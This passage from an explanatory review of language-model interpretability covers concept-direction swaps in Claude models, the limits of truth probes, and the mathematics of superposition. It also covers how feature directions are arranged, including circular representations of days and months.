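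The researchers chose the J-space directions for their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect which word the model says. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size, whereas the J-space part of the original vector is only about a quarter as long as the whole (the square root of 0.065). The test therefore shows that the J-space part has a larger effect per unit of length, but not that it has twelve times the effect in normal operation.

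Questions that require an unspoken intermediate step avoid the first problem. For example, to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first get to "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps succeeded 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept, rather than the spider direction already containing some "8".

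The gap between the two parts was smaller here. On 90 questions, the J-space part of an intermediate concept redirected the answer 61 per cent of the time, and the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time. Holding the J-space values fixed cut the remainder's rate to 6 per cent. Later computation therefore depends mostly on a small part of what a probe would find, for reasoning as well as for naming.

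The directions also work across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered "big" in Chinese, while its middle layers had strong values along the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these directions with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". As with Haiku, the two languages share part of the computation, but here the direction for an English word was enough to control an answer in Chinese.

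### Writing in a language and knowing which language it is

In the study's most revealing test of reuse, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the task.

| Task | Normal output | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
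| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, now with a French sentence in it, switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question almost always changed to match the swap, but it hardly affected how the model continued the passage or spotted the foreign sentence. The direction for the language's name was about equally active in all the tasks, so a probe would have found the same concept in each of them, even though the model used it for only some.

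So a single representation of Spanish serves many questions about Spanish, but writing Spanish seems to depend on something else. Part of this may have a simpler explanation, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the task, so the model could still draw on the unchanged passage when continuing it. A swap throughout the passage would be a stricter test.

In an experiment on line length, the researchers applied a swap at every position. To continue text with lines of about equal length, Sonnet 4.5 has to track how many characters each line contains. While it was only continuing the text, the directions for numbers were inactive, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, those directions became active, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first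 letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F, for "forty", to S. The model evidently uses one representation of line length to break lines and forms another when asked about the length. The same information can thus have two representations, only one of which is available for arbitrary use.

Removing the J-space contents more broadly similarly affected some tasks much more than others. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it fell to nearly zero when the removal covered the most layers. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then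 available in its own text.

### Why many computations can read the same directions

The study's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes read from one shared store, the global workspace. If the J-space works like that, the weights of later layers should be unusually responsive to it. The researchers fed single directions into the MLP layers and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as large for J-space directions as for random ones, while the directions along which individual neurons write produced outputs no larger than random directions did. Feeding in one direction by itself is artificial, because an MLP layer normally responds to everything in the activation at once.

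The researchers also looked for attention heads that copy J-space directions from one token to later ones. They switched off the 1 per cent of heads that did this best and tested whether the model could still report a concept they had inserted earlier in the text. The success rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. This is better evidence of a link between the heads and the shared directions than a comparison of two circuits, because it shows what the heads copy.

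The J-space's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They contrast this with their own theory of the brain, which predicts neurons specialised for the workspace. So representations in Claude can be both distributed and reusable.

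The method has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two unrelated words. Latents from a sparse autoencoder that aligned closely with the J-space sometimes had a larger effect on the MLP layers than the word directions did. The researchers take this as a sign that the word directions only approximate the ones the model uses. The readout also lists concepts without showing how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

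Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. According to the introduction to the outside commentary, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Nanda leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. The replication makes the basic effect less likely to be peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't confirm every result above.

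### A direction for truth that doesn't travel

A reusable representation of truth would be especially useful, because a single probe could then check a model's answers on any subject. Azizian and colleagues (2025) tested for one by training linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. Probes trained on different tasks pointed in very different directions and did poorly on each other's tasks. Probes limited to a few coordinates used almost entirely different ones for different tasks. Combining tasks and probes did not solve the problem either, probably because the activations for each task formed a separate cluster.

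This is strong evidence against a universal truth probe of the kind people had hoped to train from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that the model has no common representation of correctness, because a probe's direction also depends on the other features that vary in its training data. Suppose a model always represents "this answer is correct" along (1, 0). In history questions, an irrelevant feature varies along (0.5, 0.87), and in arithmetic another varies along (0.5, −0.87). The history probe that is unaffected by the first feature is (1, −0.58), and the arithmetic probe that is unaffected by the second is (1, 0.58). These probes are 60 degrees apart, although the model represents correctness along the same direction in both tasks. The history probe also gives a reading of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the irrelevant arithmetic feature, the same reading it gives for a correct answer.

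So probes can fail to transfer even when both tasks use the direction they are meant to find. A probe could also transfer without finding that direction, by picking up something else the tasks have in common, such as how confident the model's wording is. An intervention would be more decisive. If changing one direction made the model treat its answers as wrong in both history and arithmetic, its representation of correctness would have the same causal role in both. If the change worked only in history, a shared direction would be of little practical use even if it existed.

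The model may not represent "being correct" as a single property, and the same may be true of "written in capitals". Noticing a mistake in a sum may require entirely different computations from noticing that one doesn't know a date.

### The same picture from a tidy and an untidy network

Kumar and colleagues (2025) go further and doubt that ordinary training produces neatly reusable representations. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by computing a colour for every point. Some networks came from an open-ended evolutionary process in which people repeatedly picked pictures they found interesting. For comparison, they used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make other networks draw the same pictures. Every neuron has a value at every point, so one can display each neuron as a picture and see what it contributes.

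The two kinds of network produced practically the same image in very different ways. In the evolved network for a skull, the internal pictures reflected the structure of a face, and changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the image in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that large models often have such representations too.

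The experiment shows that a network can behave correctly without having reusable internal parts. It is much less clear how far this extends to language models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from reusable parts, whereas a language model processes mentions of France in millions of contexts and has limited room for separate copies of the concept. The evolved networks' history also favoured reusable parts, because people kept building new pictures out of old ones.

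The swaps in Claude are evidence against fracture for countries, since one direction served questions about capitals, languages and continents. The results for number words and line length fit fracture better. The same method mostly failed for number words, and changing the line length that the model would report left its line breaks in place. Two representations of one quantity could be the disorder that Kumar and colleagues describe, but they could equally be a sensible division of labour, with a fast routine for breaking lines and a general-purpose format for answering questions. Changing the quantity where the model first computes it could distinguish these explanations. In a well-organised network, both the line breaks and the reported count should change, while in a fractured one, either could change without the other.

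## How a layer holds more features than it has dimensions

The smallest case is the single neuron from earlier that is positive for French and negative for dogs. Its value is h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ is 1 for French text, f₂ is 1 for text that mentions a dog, and each is otherwise 0. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. How much a later layer can recover from h depends on the formula used to estimate f₁ and f₂ from it.

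A ReLU reader estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. This is exactly right when at most one of the features is active. When both are active, h is 0 and the reader misses both, which happens with probability p². The average squared error for each feature is therefore p². Always guessing the average would give an error of p(1 − p), the feature's variance, so the share of the variance that the reader explains is

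R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is 0.947. The best linear reader stays at 0.5 because half the variance of h comes from dogs. At p = 0.05 its estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 for a French text without a dog and −0.45 for an English text with one. Its error is large whenever exactly one feature is active, and such texts become rare only as fast as the features themselves, while the ReLU reader fails only when both features are active, which becomes rare much faster.

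Shi and colleagues compare this shared neuron with one that stores only French, whose reader always outputs zero for "dog". The French-only neuron has a total squared error of p, against 2p² for the shared neuron, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. The comparison slightly favours sharing, because the French-only neuron's error would be smaller if its reader output the average value for "dog" instead of zero. With that correction, sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

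### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose French is at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and a third feature, "is a poem", at (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. French prose that doesn't mention dogs produces the activation (1, 0), whose inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which correctly leaves French as the only active feature, with a value of 1.

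French prose about a dog produces (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU reader finds the right two features but halves their values. A French poem about a dog produces the sum of all three directions, which is (0, 0). English prose with no dog in it also produces (0, 0), so no reader, however complicated, can distinguish these two texts from the activation.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours. If red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart, adding equal amounts of all three does not move the point, so a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands in the same place as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3). If a colour may contain at most two of the primaries, every point corresponds to a single colour, but salmon and white are excluded. The inputs themselves therefore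 have to be sparse, and a layer that relies on this will confuse some inputs on which too many features are active.

### What training finds

People can design such arrangements by hand, but it is a separate question whether training produces them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a network small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial inputs, each a list f of feature values that are mostly zero, and trained the network to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and rebuild it. The loss for one input is

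‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, so Wf is the activation. Multiplying the activation by Wᵀ gives its inner product with every feature's direction. The numbers in b, one per feature, shift these inner products before the ReLU. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared errors over all features, and weights on the individual errors can make some features more important than others.

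How the network stores five features of differing importance in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are usually active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero on 80 per cent of inputs, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, like French and dogs on the single neuron, and drops the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

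In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature has the value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. Setting b to −0.31 for every feature removes those too, but lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Lengthening all the directions and scaling b to match can bring that reading back to 1. But b subtracts the same amount from weak and strong values, so a feature with the value 0.5 would then read as 0.28. Using b this way therefore reduces false readings on inactive features but makes readings of active ones less accurate, which is worthwhile only if most features are inactive most of the time.

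As sparsity and importance vary, the network switches abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. Their maps show the outcomes that training reached, which aren't always the best possible. Shi and colleagues also point to a calculation by Tom McGrath, published with the original study, that found another outcome. When two important features are often active and share one dimension without a bias term, the network can give both the same weight of about 0.71. It then stores roughly their sum, which doesn't show which of the two is present.

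In larger toy models, features formed triangles, tetrahedra and more complicated solids, often in separate groups perpendicular to one another. The shapes depend on the set-up. A similar model with a different loss tends to put features into one large group, and correlated features can form clusters and rings. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks.

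### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis and colleagues (2022) measured this sharing with a quantity called feature capacity, which Shi and colleagues show to be the same as the "feature dimensionality" of the original toy-model study. For feature i it is

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²

Here w_i is the feature's direction, ‖w_i‖ is its length and ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ is its inner product with direction j. The sum runs over all features, including i. If every direction has length one, the capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the feature's squared inner products with all the other directions. A feature perpendicular to every other has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each in the 120-degree triangle has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Each feature in the pentagon has 2/5.

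The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Two features with capacity 1/2 use up one dimension, and three with capacity 2/3 or five with capacity 2/5 use up two. Capacity measures only geometry. The three features in the triangle have the same capacities whether or not they are ever all active together, even though whether they are determines if anyone can recover them.

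Scherlis and colleagues also worked out when it is best for features to share dimensions, using a simpler model with a quadratic loss and independent features. The answer depends on each feature's kurtosis, which for a feature with mean zero is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its variance. Above a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution, features of intermediate importance can get a fraction of a dimension. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be 1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing becomes possible when p is below 1/3. In this model, sparsity helps because rare, large values raise the kurtosis.

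### The smallest possible overlap

The limit on total capacity also limits how far apart directions can be. Take 10,000 directions of length one in a layer with 1,000 dimensions. Their average capacity is at most 0.1, so at least one feature must have squared overlaps with the others that add up to 9 or more. Spread evenly over 9,999 other features, that is about 0.0009 each, which is an overlap of 0.03. Some pair must therefore overlap by at least 0.03. In general, for d directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

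√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which dates from 1974. Once features far outnumber dimensions, adding more features barely raises it. With 100,000 directions instead of 10,000, the minimum rises from 0.030 to 0.0315, and it never exceeds 1/√m, about 0.032 here. If a layer can work with somewhat larger overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width, so doubling the width roughly squares that number.

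The number of features active at once matters much more. Suppose every overlap is 0.03 in size and 20 other features are active, each with a strength of 1. If their contributions have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical noise in a reading is √20 × 0.03, or about 0.13. If all the signs are the same, the noise is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would usually separate active features from inactive ones, because only 21 of the roughly one million possible sign patterns push the noise above 0.5. But with about 10,000 inactive features, a false detection would still occur on about one input in five.

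As with one neuron, a step that removes small readings is essential. If 20 of the 10,000 features are active on average, a feature's variance is only 0.002, while noise of 0.13 has a variance of 0.018. Judged by R², the raw readings are therefore much worse than always guessing zero, although a threshold turns them into nearly perfect detections. Choosing better reading directions doesn't remove the problem. Shi and colleagues show that when d features in m dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best linear reader leaves at least d − m features' worth of variance unexplained. However sparse the features are, it can explain at most half the variance for two features in one dimension, and at most a tenth for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

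### Reading many active features at once

With 20 active features, an inactive feature can read as high as 0.6 and an active one as low as 1 − 19 × 0.03 = 0.43, so no single threshold separates active from inactive features in every combination. For k active features, a working threshold is guaranteed to exist if (2k − 1) × 0.03 is less than 1, which allows up to 17. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this kind of limit is exact for the toy model's reader when features are either 0 or 1, all overlaps are equal in size and as small as the Welch bound allows, and there are at least two more features than dimensions. Because the smallest overlap is about 1/√m, the number of features that can safely be active together grows like the square root of the width.

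This growth is unavoidable even with a better linear readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers one fixed linear map that must recover all d features to within an error ε, for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. A width proportional to k² log d is enough, because random directions in a layer of that width overlap by less than ε/k, so k overlaps add up to less than ε. The paper also proves that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(d/k), even if each feature is read along a different direction from the one that stores it. In any narrower layer, at least one feature receives interference from many others, and k of those can be chosen whose interference has the same sign and so adds up. This lower bound assumes a fixed ε below one half, many features, and a k that grows no faster than the logarithm of d.

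For moderate numbers of features, the paper's formula for random directions requires more dimensions than giving each feature its own. With ε = 0.5 and k = 20, it gives about 74,000 dimensions for 10,000 features (with a 99 per cent chance of success). But for ten billion features it gives only about 160,000. The guarantee is useful when there are vastly more possible features than active ones.

Adding a threshold and a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, doesn't change this growth for features that are 0 or 1. The theorem is about detection in the worst case, where a ReLU adds nothing to a threshold. This is consistent with the one-neuron example, where a ReLU made the estimates more accurate, raising R² from 0.5 to nearly 1, but a threshold on h could detect French without it whenever at most one feature was active.

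Typical inputs need far less width than the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of k active features and then draws the directions at random. In the absence of other noise, all readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

(2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

For 20 active features out of 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 2,300 dimensions instead of 74,000. The number of dimensions needed grows with k rather than k², because interference with random signs mostly cancels. The result doesn't guarantee that any one set of directions works for every combination of features, and some combinations will fail.

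Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for the toy model's reader. When directions are spread evenly and overlap little, the reader identifies random sets of active features with high probability, as long as the number of active features is well below m/log d. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions and every overlap is 1/7 in size. Their theorem guarantees that the reader recovers any three active features in this example, but the reader also recovers the set of six they show.

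According to Vompa, networks usually operate in the typical case. This is plausible, but it depends on the active features being unrelated to how the directions are arranged. In a trained model, some features often occur together, and training can adjust their directions accordingly. These features could then interfere less or more than they would if their directions were random.

These readers all handle each feature separately, whereas sparse optimisation looks for a combination of features that explains the whole activation. Basis pursuit, a standard method, picks the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. It can do better than separate readers because it attributes interference to the features that cause it instead of treating it as noise. A width of about k log(d/k) is enough for it to recover every combination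 of up to k features exactly. With 10,000 features, going from 20 active to 40 multiplies that width by about 1.8 and k² log d by 4.

The method requires known feature directions that satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which means that the layer roughly preserves the length of every sparse list of feature values. Suitable random directions satisfy this condition, but wide angles between directions don't guarantee it. For example, three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible at 120 degrees, yet they sum to zero when all three features are equally active, which is the same result as when none are active.

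| Reader | Sets of active features it must handle | Width for k active out of d | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every set of up to k | nearly k², times logarithms | values from −1 to 1, error below ε on every feature |
| One linear map | one set, independent of the directions | about k log d | random directions, small chance of failure |
| ReLU(WᵀWf + b) | every set of up to k | about k² | values 0 or 1, equal overlaps at the Welch bound |
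| ReLU(WᵀWf + b) | random sets | about k log d | values 0 or 1, low overlaps, evenly spread directions, small chance of failure |
| Sparse optimisation | every set of up to k | about k log(d/k) | known directions with restricted isometry, exact activation |

A single layer of a language model can apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, so it can read features in one step much as the ReLU reader does. Sparse optimisation takes many steps, but Vompa notes that transformers can provably carry out iterative methods of this kind, so a model could pack features more densely than a linear probe can read. However, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. The widths in the table cover only storing and recovering values, and computing new features from those values can require considerably more width.

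### Evidence from language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tried to use this theory to explain why wider models predict better, including real language models. They started from the toy model and made some features more frequent than others. They controlled how many features the model stored by setting the training rule to either shrink the feature vectors or push their lengths towards one.

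When the model stored few features, its loss came mostly from the ones it left out, so the effect of extra width depended on how common those features were. When it stored all of them, the loss came from interference between features. The average squared overlap between directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. It fell faster when the frequencies dropped off very steeply, but token frequencies in text don't drop off that steeply.

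Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They split each model's loss into a part that shrinks with width and a part that doesn't, such as the unpredictability of language itself, and fitted

loss = C/m^α + constant

The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a prediction of 1. At that value, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the part that depends on width, instead of half. Published results on the Chinchilla models imply a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to 1 but fall below it by more than the stated errors.

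The comparison treats tokens as the features and measures overlaps between the rows of the model's final matrix, which has one row per token. These models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular. The matrix therefore has more directions than dimensions. However, being a particular token is a different kind of feature from the text being in French, which a model has to represent in its middle layers. The overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, but the overlaps between random directions would too, so this measurement alone doesn't show that training arranged the rows well.

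The exponent doesn't establish the cause either. Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement should come from depth, so they must also assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. An earlier theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, because many parameters with the same function average out their noise. Liu and colleagues reply that this theory applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. An experiment that changed the overlaps while keeping width and depth fixed would be more convincing. Their toy model passes a version of this test, since storing more features at the same width gave a lower loss.

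Guha measured overlaps between the vectors that represent tokens at the input. For each of dozens of open models, he estimated how much accidental overlap the model tolerates by taking the average cosine similarity between token vectors plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two groups. The estimate was below 0.1 in one group, mostly wider models, and above 0.2 in the other. Average similarities in the latter group were typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so the vectors were far from perpendicular. Nearly all models in that group use the same matrix for input and output tokens, but that doesn't fully explain the split.

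Guha hypothesises that what holds for token vectors also holds for features. He argues that both occupy the residual stream and that later layers read both through inner products. But in the low-overlap models, the similarities between token vectors also look much like those at the start of training, when the vectors were random. The near-perpendicular vectors could therefore be left over from initialisation, rather than show how the model manages interference between learned features.

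Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain millions of latents, far more than the activation space has dimensions. Guha treats this as direct evidence of superposition. Because many of the latents are interpretable, the layer probably represents more properties than it has dimensions. But researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

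## How feature directions are arranged

Interference between features that tend to occur together can be useful. For example, a text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, so some of the interference between those two features is correct information, which a model can learn to use during training. The theory of superposition above assumes that interference is harmful, which is true for unrelated features, so the best arrangement keeps their directions as far apart as possible.

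### When interference helps

Suppose a single dimension stores two features, "is in French" and "contains the word *le*", each with a weight of 0.71. For a text with both features, the reading for French is 0.71² + 0.71² = 1, which is correct even though half of it is interference from *le*. A text with only one of the features gives a reading of 0.5 for both. In McGrath's solution for independent features, the same weights lost the difference between the features, but that matters little here because the two are nearly always both present or both absent.

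Prieto and colleagues worked out the general case. In the toy model, the estimate of feature i before the ReLU is

‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j + b_i

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the second is interference. Suppose the d features are so strongly correlated that their values vary in only m independent ways. A layer with m dimensions can then have feature directions for which the interference equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i plus a constant. Apart from that constant, the two terms add up to f_i, so the reading is correct without a ReLU.

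This arrangement also needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to m, the number of dimensions. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a length of about one for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about d, the number of features. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 for the shared arrangement and about 10,000 for the ReLU one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

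Features of real text are only partly correlated in this way. Prieto and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on Wikipedia to see how it would arrange such features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, the words' directions clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports or verbs. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

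When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model barely recovered it. In real passages it recovered the word much better (R² above 0.5), because related words added to the reading. Interference improved the reading in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". The model still used its ReLU, along with a negative bias, to suppress false readings in passages with similar words but no "Beatles".

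A word can also cluster with related words even when the model stores too little information to tell whether that word is present. Words that the autoencoder recovered poorly, with R² below 0.3, still clustered by meaning. Sensible clusters are therefore weak evidence that a layer represents each concept in them.

The setting is artificial because the features are words and the only task is to remember them. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which also rewards remembering words.

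### Overlap that follows human judgements

In the Gemma 3 experiment described earlier, moving "winter" towards beautiful also moved it towards kind. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the directions behind this effect with a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on scales such as kind–cruel. For 301 words and 28 scales, they measured how far each word's token vector pointed along each scale's direction. These measurements correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

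The scales overlapped in a similar way. Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for the most variation in a dataset. Three of these directions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across the 28 scales. They resembled three dimensions that psychologists have found in such surveys since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

Steering one feature disturbs others according to how closely their directions align with its own, so someone planning to steer a feature can estimate the side effects in advance. If features overlapped only because space is limited, steering would disturb an arbitrary set of them. The evidence comes from the vectors of single tokens at the model's input and from asking the model which of two opposites it associates with a word. Features in the middle layers may behave differently.

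### An inner product for separable concepts

Side effects would be easier to avoid if concepts that can vary separately had perpendicular directions. However, as with queries and keys, stretching the token vectors at the output and compensating in the final activations changes the angles but not the model's scores. Whether two directions are perpendicular therefore depends on how one measures angles.

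Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, chose a measure by appealing to meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. English versus French and male versus female are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. Their proposal is

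⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This is the same as whitening, which rescales the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking the ordinary inner product. Suppose the variance of the token vectors is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary inner product of 3. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The measure also solves the original problem, because stretching the token vectors changes Σ in a way that exactly cancels the effect on the inner product.

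Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces side effects but object that it discards information. For example, people associate kindness with beauty, even though the two can vary separately. When they whitened the token vectors, the average correlation with the human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. Whitening is better for changing one concept alone, while the original angles reveal more about which concepts the model associates with each other.

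Park and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They tested two predictions on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. The first is that each step down the hierarchy is perpendicular to the vector it starts from, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at a right angle to the vector for "animal". The second is that the vectors for the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

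A serious objection is that random vectors also pass both tests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose 100 of them, each of length one, are labeled animals, any 20 of those are also labeled mammals, and each category is represented by the average of its members. The animal vector's inner product with itself is about 1/100, and so is its inner product with the mammal vector, because each mammal is one of the 100 animals. Its inner product with the step from animal to mammal is the difference between these numbers, which is about zero. The right angle therefore comes from averaging over nested groups and would appear for any nested lists of unrelated words. Simplices are even easier to get, since any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length form an almost regular simplex.

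One possible reply is to test words that were not used to compute the averages. If the vectors were random, a new animal word would have an inner product of about zero with the animal vector. If the model represents being an animal, the inner product should be about as large as it is for the animal words used in the average, while words for tools should have a much smaller one. This result would be evidence of a direction for "animal", which is a weaker claim than the proposed geometry of hierarchies. Testing that geometry requires a prediction that would not hold if the categories were shuffled.

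### Circles for days and months

In language models, the days of the week mostly lie near a plane, in calendar order around a circle, rather than forming a simplex with every day equally far from every other. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues) counts such an arrangement as one feature with several dimensions only if it can't be split into simpler parts. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might if each had its own direction.

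One study grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and looked for groups that could not be split into separate, simpler features. It found circular arrangements for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Most of the other groups that scored well on this test were hard to interpret, so it is unclear how common such features are.

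They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle to the activations at the word "Monday", moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside that plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle to represent the day, it should answer as if the prompt had named the new one. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activation at that word. Because they averaged out everything else, the test shows that the plane is enough to convey the day, but it doesn't rule out other copies of the same information elsewhere in the activation.

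A second version started from the plane that the autoencoder found in layer 8 of Mistral, instead of a plane fitted to the prompts. It was slightly less effective in layer 8 but still worked in layer 6, where a circle fitted only to layer 8 had no effect. This suggests that the autoencoder's plane is closer to the one the model uses.

| Model | Day questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
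|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing a day or month | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 small has clean circles in its activations but does no better than guessing at arithmetic, so finding a circle does not show that a model can use it for arithmetic.

A model may answer correctly without doing the arithmetic on the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked what month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 into February. Arithmetic on the circle would instead mean rotating it, for example by two-sevenths of a full turn to add two days to Monday.

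When the researchers copied part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. This second swap worked in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. The sum appears at the last token in layer 18, but a circle for the answer can't be found reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25. So the circle seems to hold the month named in the question and, later, the month in the answer, while the addition happens in a different format.

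### One circle or twelve directions

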